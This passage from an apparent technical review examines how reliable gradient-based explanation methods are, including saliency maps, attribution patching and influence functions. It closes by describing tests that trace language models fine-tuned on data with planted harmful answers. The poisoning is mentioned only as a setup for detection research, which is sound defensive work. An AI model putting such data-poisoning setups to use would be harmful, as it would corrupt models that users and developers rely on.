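Seeing the network's guess made participants more accurate, but adding a map made no significant difference. Their average error was also 8.0 years when they saw no map and the network was introduced as a fallible teammate called Pat. Most participants found the explanations reasonable even when the maps highlighted the wall behind the person.

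Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's answers were to the network's guess. Faulty maps didn't significantly reduce trust, even for photographs where the guess was far off. But the estimates are imprecise, and random maps could have moved answers up to 1.5 years further from the network's guess. One participant noticed that the network seemed bad at finding faces but added that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

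This was a sensible policy, since the guesses came from a good network. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that strange maps don't alarm people than that people would approve a bad model. A quality tester has more reason than someone guessing ages to care when a model reaches a correct answer in the wrong way.

### Deciding whether a label is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay participants whether a network had labelled a photograph correctly. They planned to include the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but dropped all three after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. The main study therefore provides little evidence about the methods whose instability is best documented.

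It compared Grad-CAM with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most increase the score for a class. A third kind of heat map came from a separate program that finds the main object in a picture without using the classifier at all. Another group saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. Everyone also saw the network's confidence. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements:

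| Shown in addition to the confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Main-object map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

These scores are low partly because the researchers included many misclassified and deliberately altered images. When they reweighted the unaltered ImageNet photographs to match the usual mix of easy and hard cases, people with heat maps scored up to 88.8%, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the network's confidence. People who saw the main-object map also did better than those who saw only confidence, so some of the benefit may come from directing attention to the object, which doesn't require explaining the network.

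Extremal Perturbation made people significantly worse at judging a model's dog-breed classifications. Grad-CAM led to a small drop that could be due to chance. A map that highlights a terrier's face doesn't much help someone who can't tell terrier breeds apart. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 AI experts, who did significantly better when shown similar training images than when shown Grad-CAM maps.

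### The map, the reader or the task

A poor result in these studies has at least three possible causes. The map may not show the fault, the reader may not understand a map that does, or the task may be one where a map adds nothing useful. The first two are hard to tell apart with a real network because its correct map is unknown.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, got around this by simulating both the AI and its explanations. Their 200 participants saw a wiggly curve with a hidden peak or dip, which determined whether the AI assigned it to class A or class B. The random part of the curve had similar peaks and dips, so people needed the heat map to find the right one. After 20 practice curves with feedback, they predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. The researchers shifted the highlighted region so that it overlapped the correct one by a known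 amount:

| Overlap with the correct region | Average accuracy | Participants who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. At 70% overlap, the maps had lost most of their value, although most of the highlighted region was still correct. The study couldn't determine whether maps with 85% overlap were worse than maps with 100%, but it does show that errors in a map can mislead people even when the map looks as convincing as an accurate one.

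Even when the maps were correct, with full overlap, some participants predicted the AI very well and others stayed near chance. Some curves may have been ambiguous, but that would lower everyone's score and doesn't explain why people with equally good maps did so differently. Since the maps were correct and the task required them, the difference probably came from the participants. Baer and colleagues don't know why some of them failed.

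A heat map may leave out something readers need. It shows where to look but not what to look for, and people in this experiment had to discover for themselves that the peak or dip mattered, not the slope or position. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proposes that this limit is general. It found that maps failed to help when the important regions of different classes looked alike, however faithful the maps were. If a network separates two breeds by the texture of their ears, highlighting the ears in both may not show readers how the network distinguishes them.

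The task can matter just as much. Chu and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people used LIME explanations to pick the better of two models about 90% of the time. Alqaraawi and colleagues object that the experiment had no group without explanations, so people might have chosen well anyway. Still, comparing two models is plausibly easier than judging one, because the sound model's explanations show what the faulty model's should look like. An engineer with only one network could train a second on cleaner data for comparison.

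The cause of a failure determines what might fix it. If a program like the classifier of Cardozo and colleagues can't tell sound models from faulty ones by their maps, training people to read the maps won't help. If the program can but people can't, a better display or more practice might help. If people already find the fault without maps, as they did with the mislabelled dogs in the 2020 study, the study needs a fault that is harder to find to test whether maps help.

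### Short tasks, familiar pictures and few experts

Participants in these studies had little time to learn. The age-guessers spent about six seconds on each photograph, and the typical participant in the study by Baer and colleagues finished in 12 minutes. An engineer might work with the same network for months and learn which oddities in its maps are harmless. Few participants were experts. Only 51 of the 200 in the 2022 study described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and few of the others would ever have to debug a network at work.

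Most of the pictures showed animals, everyday objects or faces, which people can judge for themselves. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that this may be why participants in 2020 relied on the predictions. Someone who can't tell whether a prediction about a molecule or an X-ray is right might pay more attention to the map, which could help or mislead them. A clinician also brings knowledge that these participants lacked.

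Participants in the experiments also couldn't erase a suspicious tag and run the network again, or ask for the map of a different class. The studies didn't test how people react when retraining or a new noise level changes a map. An engineer who saw several such maps differ would probably trust each one less, but someone who sees only one of them wouldn't know that the others differ.

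## Measurements of gradient estimates in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To explain its output, engineers ask which earlier tokens and which components inside the model mattered. Gradients give quick estimates for both. Researchers can also measure a component's exact effect by intervening in the model, so they can check gradient estimates for components more directly than they can check most saliency maps.

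### Choosing which token to explain

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. An answer of 50 tokens therefore comes from 50 predictions, and each has its own gradient. The usual choice is to differentiate the log-probability of one generated token, given all the tokens before it:

f(x) = log P(token T | tokens 1 to T − 1)

Suppose a model answers a question about Australia with "The capital is Sydney". To trace the mistake, an engineer should explain the token "Sydney". Explaining the summed log-probabilities of the whole answer would mix the causes of the factual error with the causes of "The" and "is". She could also explain the difference between the logits for "Sydney" and "Canberra".

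The inputs to this prediction include the earlier words of the answer, so part of the attribution may go to "capital" in the answer instead of to words in the question. Explaining why the model produced "capital" requires another attribution map. As in text classifiers, the ranking of tokens can also depend on how the method reduces each token's gradient to one score.

### Preferences for certain positions and words

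In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested whether attribution methods favour certain positions or words when neither should matter. They used BERT and a 2024 successor, ModernBERT, as classifiers, so the results are only indirect evidence about models that write text.

The first experiment used meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. In one dataset, the only tokens were full stops and commas. The classifiers had nothing to learn and performed at about chance level. For ten random seeds and six attribution methods, Kamp and colleagues recorded which position held the top-ranked token in each of 1,000 test sequences. If a method had no preference, each position should come top equally often. The table shows how far the results were from this even spread, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1:

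| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients times input | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The input gradient had the strongest position preference, and in ModernBERT this preference was mostly for the start of the sequence. Averaged over methods, position preference was weaker in ModernBERT than in BERT on two of the three artificial datasets and equal on the third. The average preference for particular tokens was stronger in ModernBERT on all three.

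Kamp and colleagues expect these preferences to come from the attribution methods, since the data contained no useful positions or words. But a network that has learned nothing about the task still computes some function, and its earlier training may have made that function most sensitive to the first token. If so, the input gradient correctly highlights that token. Either way, a highlighted first token may have nothing to do with the task. Two standard checks, which measure how the prediction changes when someone deletes the top token or everything else, gave scores near zero for every method and didn't distinguish the input gradient from the others.

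The second experiment used real sentences. Each text had three sentences, and either all of them or none of them described a cause, with words such as "because". The classifiers were given every ordering of each trio and reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) above 0.98. If one sentence contains the strongest signal, the explanation's top-ranked token should move with that sentence and appear in each of the three positions a third of the time. The results were fairly close to this, although BERT's top-ranked token was more often in the last sentence, especially when no sentence described a cause.

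This is mildly reassuring, since position effects seem to be weaker when the signal is clear. However, a preference for certain positions is also harder to detect among three sentences than among 20 tokens. An engineer can run the same test on a single prompt by reordering its sentences and checking whether the highlight moves with the words or stays in the same place.

### Flat regions in models that write text

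Saturation affects language models too. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* with the function log(1 + exp(z)), where z is a weighted sum of the inputs. At z = −10, the gradient is only 0.000045. Raising z to 10 increases the output by 10, but the gradient at −10 predicts an increase of 0.0009.

Their method, HETA, combines three quantities for each earlier token. The first estimates how much information flows from that token to the prediction through the model's attention layers. The second uses second derivatives to measure how sharply the log-probability curves as the token's numbers change. The third masks the token and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. The final score is

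flow × (β × curvature + γ × masking effect)

where β and γ set the balance between the last two.

The curvature term helps only a little in flat regions. At z = −10 the second derivative is also 0.000045, so including it raises the predicted increase only to about 0.01. A second-order formula can be exact if it uses the curvature at the right point between the start and the end, but nobody knows that point in advance, and HETA uses the curvature at the start. Masking is more likely to detect the effect because it changes the input, but multiplying by the flow can still hide the effect if the flow estimate is too low.

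To compare methods on models that generate text, Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 paragraphs, each containing an irrelevant piece of a story, then a scientific fact and a question about that fact. In one paragraph, a story about returning to a village after a winter storm precedes a sentence about photosynthesis. Each method is used to explain the first token of the model's answer. The method's score is the attribution on relevant tokens in the science passage minus the attribution on the story.

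HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four models, while Integrated Gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41. But these figures don't fit the stated definition. The attributions for a paragraph are supposed to add up to 1, and HETA's are never negative, so its score couldn't exceed 1. This makes the size of HETA's lead hard to interpret.

The design also depends on the model getting its answer from the paragraph. If the model learned during training that photosynthesis happens in leaves, it may rely mostly on the question. Removing the science sentence and running the model again would identify these cases, and a fair test should leave them out.

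### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Activation patching measures what would happen to the output if one component behaved as it did on a different input. The component might be a single neuron or an attention head, which moves information from one token to another. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use a pair of prompts that each name a city and leave the model to complete the country. One names Barcelona and the other Beijing. Measuring one component takes three steps:

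1. Run the model on the Barcelona prompt and record the log-probability of "Spain".
2. Run it on the Beijing prompt and save the component's activation, which is the number or list of numbers that it computes.
3. Run the Barcelona prompt again with the saved Beijing activation in place of the component's own, and record how much the log-probability of "Spain" changes.

A large fall suggests that the component carries information the model needs to answer "Spain". The result is exact for this pair of prompts, but every component needs its own run. Kramár and colleagues calculate that testing every neuron in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt would take 2.7 billion runs, because each neuron has a separate activation at every token.

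Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate. If a is a component's activation on the first prompt, δ is the change needed to reach its value on the second, and M is the output being measured, then

exact effect: Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate: Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

The estimate multiplies the slope at the original activation by the size of the change. One backward pass gives the slopes for all components, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate every effect.

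### How the estimate can have the wrong sign

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same for the whole change. Suppose the output depends on a component's activation as

M(a) = a − a²

and the activation starts at 0. The slope there is 1, so a change of 2 gives an estimate of +2. The true effect is M(2) − M(0) = (2 − 4) − 0 = −2. An engineer would conclude that the patch raises the output when it actually lowers it by the same amount.

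The missing part is the second-order term, which is half the second derivative times the square of the change. Here it is ½ × (−2) × 2² = −4, and adding it to +2 gives the correct −2. Smaller changes cause less trouble:

| Change in activation | Gradient estimate | Second-order term | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | −2 |

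At a change of 1, a component with no effect appears important in the estimate. At a change of 2, ranking by absolute size would put the component in the right place, but its estimate would have the wrong sign.

The error also depends on the direction of the patch. When the patch goes from 2 back to 0, the slope is −3 and the change is −2, so the estimate is +6, while the true effect is +2. The estimate now has the right sign but is three times the true size. Researchers patch in both directions, and the gradient estimates for the two directions can have different errors even when the exact effects are equal and opposite, as they are here.

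### Components that attribution patching misses

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to choose candidate components, then apply activation patching to the highest-ranked ones. The second step removes components whose estimates were too high, but it can't recover important components whose estimates were too low for them to be checked, so the researchers focus on those missed components.

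One cause of error in gradient estimates is saturated attention. An attention head computes a score for each earlier token from a "query" and a "key", two lists of numbers, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If there are two tokens and the first one's score is higher by 8, the first gets a weight of 0.9997. Patching a key might change the difference to −8, which moves almost all the attention to the second token. The first token's weight then changes by −0.999, but the gradient estimate of the change is −0.005 because the softmax is nearly flat at the starting point.

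The fix is to recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and also through later layers. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is +1. A 10% error in the indirect effect turns −9 into −9.9 and shrinks the estimated total to +0.1. To reduce this problem, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, then average the absolute values of the estimates. An accidental cancellation is unlikely to occur in every pass.

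For Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, this second remedy greatly improved the ranks of three badly underestimated neurons on the city prompt. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, which fits the cancellation explanation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. The remedy helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because such cancellations tend to be specific to one prompt.

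Even without these remedies, attribution patching found the important components with less computation than the non-gradient alternatives the study tested, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated text fragments. To check for misses, Kramár and colleagues also suggest patching random groups of the unchecked components, which gives a statistical upper limit on the effect of any single component that the ranking missed.

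### Curvature from the rest of the network

Saturated attention is a problem close to the patched component. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error usually comes from further downstream, in how the rest of the network responds. They write the error as

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's activation. The first term generalises the −4 in the worked example, and the remainder Φ is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ bounds how quickly the second derivatives change during the patch.

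The second derivatives in H depend on every later layer. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function, or local curvature, is easier to compute but was nearly useless for predicting the error. Across three families of models, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than leaving them uncorrected.

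To find unreliable estimates, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |Δ̂|

In the worked example, this reliability score is 4/2 = 2. Despite the name, a higher score means a less reliable estimate. A score near 0 means curvature makes little difference, while a score around 1 means curvature could cancel the estimate or reverse its sign.

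On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates whose error exceeded 50%. It also flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The score is therefore reasonable for choosing which estimates to check, but a poor basis for discarding them.

Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the flagged components to save computation, and report that on one task this gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation. But the score's numerator is the correction itself, so anyone who has scored every component has already computed the basic correction for all of them and might as well apply it everywhere. The score is more useful for deciding where to use extra computation for a more accurate correction or for activation patching.

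### The cost of the correction

The table H would be very large, but the correction needs only its product with δ. Software can compute this product by taking the gradient, multiplying it by δ and differentiating again. On three small models, this took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

For models with 8 billion parameters or more, the one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the task. Zhang and Wang estimate that averaging the gradient over ten steps for each head separately, as Integrated Gradients does, would take about 25 days.

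This speed advantage comes from handling all the heads in one calculation, but each head's correction then includes its interactions with all the other heads, while activation patching changes only one head at a time. Suppose M(a, b) = a × b, and both activations change from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone has no effect, and the gradient correctly gives 0 for both, but the combined calculation would add ½ to each. The corrections reduced the error in almost every test, so either such interactions were usually small or the experiments corrected heads separately.

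### Where the correction helps and where it fails

Most of the tests used attention heads. In the name task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the factual task, it completes a statement of fact, and the second prompt has a random token in one position. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

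| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The one-step correction more than doubled the error for Pythia-410M on the name task. This can happen when the change is large enough. For example, if M(a) = 1 − exp(−a) and a goes from 0 to 4, the true effect is 0.98. The gradient estimate is 4 and the second-order term is −8, so the corrected estimate is −4, which has the wrong sign and a larger error than the original estimate. Splitting the change into five equal steps and recomputing the slope and curvature at each one gives 0.86. The theoretical upper bound on the error falls with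 the square of the number of steps.

On the factual task, even the five-step correction left errors of 41% to 57%, and using more steps may not fix them. Averaging the gradient along one head's path should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, for the same reason that Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness. But on the name task with Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Part of the remaining error probably has another source, such as a mismatch between the path calculation and the patching measurement.

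The five most important heads are a hard test for attribution patching. Across all heads, its median error was between 4% and 7% on four models, and the one-step correction reduced this to about 1%. Errors were larger for neurons patched before their activation function, with medians of about 33% to 35%, which the correction lowered to between 12% and 16%. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses activations as a large set of mostly inactive features. For about 2,500 such features in each of two layers of GPT-2, the uncorrected estimates already had a correlation above 0.999 with the exact effects. This result is encouraging for methods that trace such features, including attribution graphs, but it covers only one small model and one task.

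Zhang and Wang also compared their one-step correction with the remedies of Kramár and colleagues. On Pythia-410M's attention heads, the median error was 4.4% for plain attribution patching, 2.9% with those remedies and 1.0% with the one-step correction. But Zhang and Wang had to write their own version of the earlier method, and their description of how it handles cancellation doesn't match the original, so the comparison may not be fair.

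A GPT-2 head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect of the model's 144 heads, at 0.77, but attribution patching estimated 0.17 and ranked it 27th. Its reliability score of 1.32 was well above the cutoff, and the correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. Without the correction, anyone who kept only the top 20 heads would have missed it, although that list still contained 19 of the true top 20.

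### Circuits found from resampled data

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that researchers identify as producing a behaviour. To find one, they usually estimate every connection's effect across many prompts, average the results and keep the highest-scoring connections. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied how much the resulting circuit depends on the prompts and on the details of the method.

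They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on the name task, on matching a verb to a singular or plural noun, and on completing a range of years with a later year. For each model and task, they created 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed. They then found a circuit from each dataset using a version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps.

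They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 have an overlap of 14/26, or 0.54. The average overlap was 0.56, but it varied widely:

| Model and task | Average overlap | Inputs where the circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, verbs | 1.00 | 8% |
| GPT-2, names | 0.67 | 11% |
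| Llama, verbs | 0.66 | 80% |
| Llama, names | 0.39 | 66% |
| Llama, years | 0.42 | 21% |
| Llama (instructions), verbs | 0.69 | 75% |
| Llama (instructions), names | 0.34 | 69% |
| Llama (instructions), years | 0.33 | 21% |

The last column shows that on the verb and name tasks, the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model on most inputs, so they were poor explanations however consistently the method found them. Llama's verb circuits were about as stable as GPT-2's name circuits but much less faithful. Low overlap is more worrying on the year task, where the Llama circuits agreed with the model on 79% of inputs but still differed greatly from one another.

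Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is at least 0.8. That may be too strict for small circuits. Some of the Llama circuits had only six connections, and two such circuits that share five of their six connections have an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71.

New datasets from the same general source gave a higher average overlap of 0.79, and rewording the prompts gave 0.80. Part of the gap may come from the resampling, since drawing with repeats leaves out about 37% of the original prompts on average. The circuits from the new datasets also matched the models much better on the name task, so the datasets probably differed in other ways too.

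### Exact effects also vary between prompts

Méloux and colleagues also measured patching effects in GPT-2 small exactly, without estimating them from gradients. The effect of a connection still varied from prompt to prompt, and the standard deviation was often about half the average effect. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. The gradient estimate therefore adds variation, but a good deal remains without it.

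The variation in exact effects may accurately reflect how the model works, though Méloux and colleagues describe it as a fundamental instability. Kramár and colleagues, for example, found a few components that mattered only for one particular name. Variation between prompts doesn't prevent a precise average. If the standard deviation is half the average, 100 independent prompts determine it to within about 5%.

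The method can keep a connection when run on one sample of prompts and drop it on another, even if every effect is measured exactly. Suppose a connection has an effect of 3 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half, so its true average is 1. A sample of ten prompts with seven of the first kind gives an average of 1.8, and a sample of ten with three gives 0.2. With a cutoff of 1, the connection is included in the first circuit but not the second. Larger samples make this less likely, except for connections whose true average is very close to the cutoff.

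### What a better gradient can't fix

Using more prompts can't show how the method should be set up. On the year task with the instruction-trained Llama model, one setup produced a circuit of 28 connections. A second setup, which combined scores across prompts differently and used different replacement activations, produced a circuit of ten. The two circuits shared three connections, but they disagreed with the full model on almost the same share of inputs, 19% and 20%. An engineer would have little reason to prefer either circuit based on the scores or this test of faithfulness.

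The circuits aren't arbitrary, however. When Méloux and colleagues varied several choices at once and produced 330 circuits for GPT-2 on the year task, only 464 of the model's 32,491 possible connections appeared in any of them. Seven connections appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, so claims about those seven are much safer than claims about a whole circuit.

The choice of the second prompt, often called the corruption, changes what the comparison measures. Replacing Barcelona with Beijing changes both the city and the country, while replacing it with Seville changes only the city. A component that represents the country may therefore have a large effect in the first comparison and none in the second, even if both effects are measured exactly. Similarly, when Méloux and colleagues corrupted GPT-2's input with random noise, the circuits they found changed with the strength of the noise.

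The second-order correction and direct activation patching reduce only the approximation error. To address sampling variation, an engineer needs to use more prompts and report how much the result changes between samples. For choices such as the cutoff and the corruption, the engineer can repeat the analysis with reasonable alternatives and see which components remain.

An engineer investigating one wrong answer has an easier problem than someone looking for a general circuit. She doesn't need an average over prompts, so sampling variation doesn't arise, and she can use activation patching to check the few components with the highest estimates. She still has to choose a second prompt, which should differ from the first in the detail she suspects caused the mistake.

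## Checks on tracing behaviour to training examples

If a language model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, activation patching can help locate the components that produced the answer. But the fix may be to correct the training data, and for that an engineer would need to know which examples caused the mistake. She could delete one example, retrain the model and see whether the mistake disappears, but testing a million examples this way would take a million training runs. Influence functions use gradients to estimate the effect of deleting an example without retraining.

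### The influence formula

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the technique from statistics to modern machine learning. Let L be the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on one example. The influence of a training example z on the loss for a test example t is

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Both gradients are taken with respect to the model's weights. From right to left, the factors are:

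- ∇L(z) gives the direction and strength with which the training example pushes on the weights.
- H⁻¹ converts that push into a movement of the weights. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and the same push moves the weights further where the loss curves less.
- ∇L(t) converts the movement into a change in the test loss.

The influence I is the rate at which the test loss changes as the training example z is given more weight. Deleting one of n examples reduces its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in the test loss is −I/n. Some papers define influence as the effect of removing an example, so their formula for it has no minus sign.

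Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and predicts θ for every input. Its loss on an example with target y is (θ − y)². Ten training targets average 3, so training ends at θ = 3. One of these targets is 12, perhaps because of a typing error. The test target is 0.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Training gradient, 2(3 − 12) | −18 |
| Inverse of the curvature, which is 2 | ½ |
| Test gradient, 2(3 − 0) | 6 |
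| Influence, −(6 × ½ × −18) | 54 |
| Predicted change in test loss after deletion, −54/10 | −5.4 |
| Actual change after retraining | −5 |

Retraining on the other nine targets gives θ = 2, so the test loss falls from 9 to 4. The estimate is correct that the 12 is harmful. It is slightly off because it approximates a curved loss with a straight line, but the error is small because the distance is short.

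### Assumptions that deep networks break

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that H has an inverse. Deep networks usually violate all three assumptions. Their loss has many minima, so retraining from a new random start can lead to a different one. Engineers often stop training early, so further training would change the weights even if nobody deleted an example.

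In the earlier model with duplicated features, shifting weight from one copy to the other doesn't affect the training loss, so the curvature in that direction is zero and H has no inverse. The usual fix, damping, adds a small number λ to the diagonal of H, but this also changes the estimate. In the one-parameter example, λ = 2 would halve the influence from 54 to 27.

Koh and Liang acknowledged that the theory does not hold for such networks, but reported that the estimates still helped them debug models and find errors in datasets.

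### How well the estimates match retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the estimates by deleting one training example at a time, continuing training from the existing weights and measuring the change in test loss. They started with a network small enough to compute H exactly, trained on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deepening it to eight layers also lowered it considerably.

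For larger networks, they tested the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on one test image, the one with the highest loss. These are some of the rank correlations:

| Network | MNIST digits: weight decay | MNIST digits: none | CIFAR-10 photographs: weight decay | CIFAR-10 photographs: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
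| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, agreement fell as networks got deeper, and weight decay always improved it. On CIFAR-10, weight decay reduced agreement for VGG13 and ResNet18. However, a single test image is a weak basis for comparing networks, because the correlation for the small convolutional network ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the image.

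Ghorbani and colleagues calculated that in a simple network, influence estimates become more sensitive to tiny changes in the test input as the number of input features grows. A change to a photograph too small to see could therefore change which training examples appear responsible for its label.

### Was the comparison fair?

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width, which weakens the evidence about both on that dataset. They suspect that the retraining procedure causes much of the apparent fragility. When they retrained a network on MNIST, its test loss jumped sharply, which suggests that it had left the minimum that the influence estimate describes. But they also found that the estimates agreed poorly with retraining results for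 larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so an engineer still can't count on them to predict what retraining such a network will do.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that influence functions give good answers to a different question. They divide the disagreement with retraining into five parts. Two are approximation errors: treating the response to a deletion as a straight line, and inverting H only roughly. The other three are differences in what the two procedures measure:

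- Retraining may start from random weights, while the influence formula describes changes near the trained ones.
- Damping keeps the weights close to their current values, and retraining doesn't.
- Retraining can continue to improve a network whose training stopped early.

In their experiments on neural networks, these three differences were larger than the two approximation errors. They found no strong relationship between network depth and the size of any part, but they agree with Basu and colleagues that weight decay improves the match.

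The one-parameter model illustrates the effect of stopping early. Suppose training had stopped at θ = 3.5 instead of 3. Retraining without the 12 would end at 2, a change of −1.5, but −0.5 of that comes from finishing the training. The influence formula predicts a change of −0.85.

Bae and colleagues propose a different standard, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It asks how the weights would change if the network had to fit z less well while keeping its predictions on the training data, and its weights, close to what they are now. For the model stopped at 3.5, the PBRF without damping gives a change of −0.94, much closer to the influence estimate than full retraining is. The same pattern appeared in real networks trained on MNIST. The table shows rank correlations with the influence estimates:

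| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

These correlations are imprecise because Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 random examples per network, but the difference between the first and last columns is too large to be a coincidence.

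This defence may help an engineer who wants to know which examples her existing network depends on, because the PBRF concerns that network. Bae and colleagues also report that the PBRF can identify mislabelled data. But if she plans to delete the highest-ranked examples and train a new model, she needs to know what retraining will do, and the estimates were close to useless for predicting that in these tests.

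### Retraining is a noisy standard

The studies of saliency maps across seeds found that two training runs on the same data can produce different networks. A change in the loss after deleting an example and retraining may therefore have nothing to do with the example. When Basu and colleagues tested influence estimates on ImageNet, the correlations with the retraining results were below 0.15. They then continued training on all the data, and the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.68. The effect of deleting a single image among 1.2 million would be hard to detect against changes of that size.

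Averaging over runs reduces the noise, but can require a very large number of runs. If deleting an example changes the loss by 0.01 on average, and the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, the difference is twice its standard error only after about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) define influence as a change in the distribution of a model's outputs over training runs. They describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". A low correlation with one retrained network doesn't show that an influence estimate is wrong, because even a perfect estimate of the distribution couldn't predict the outcome of one random run.

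This definition also covers effects that an average misses. Suppose every network gives a patient a 50% risk when a certain example is in the training data, but without it, half the networks give 10% and half give 90%. The average is still 50%, but the networks now disagree widely about the same patient. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder case in a small regression task, where deleting one point barely changed the average prediction but greatly increased the spread. On MNIST, they used influence functions to choose examples whose removal should reduce the variance between runs, and the variance fell when they retrained without those examples.

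They also prove that influence functions can approximate this change in distribution without assuming a single minimum. The proof still assumes that training settles into a local minimum, and the experiments used small networks.

### Planted examples in language models

For a language model, H is far too large to invert exactly, so most methods approximate it or leave it out. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses gradients with respect to the model's internal activations instead of its weights. Its method, Representation Gradient Tracing (RepT), builds a signature vector for each example from the activation at the last token of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response. RepT ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their signatures and that of the bad output, and treats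 the most similar as the most influential.

To test it, Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on data with planted faults:

- In one dataset, 250 of 5,000 examples contained harmful answers.
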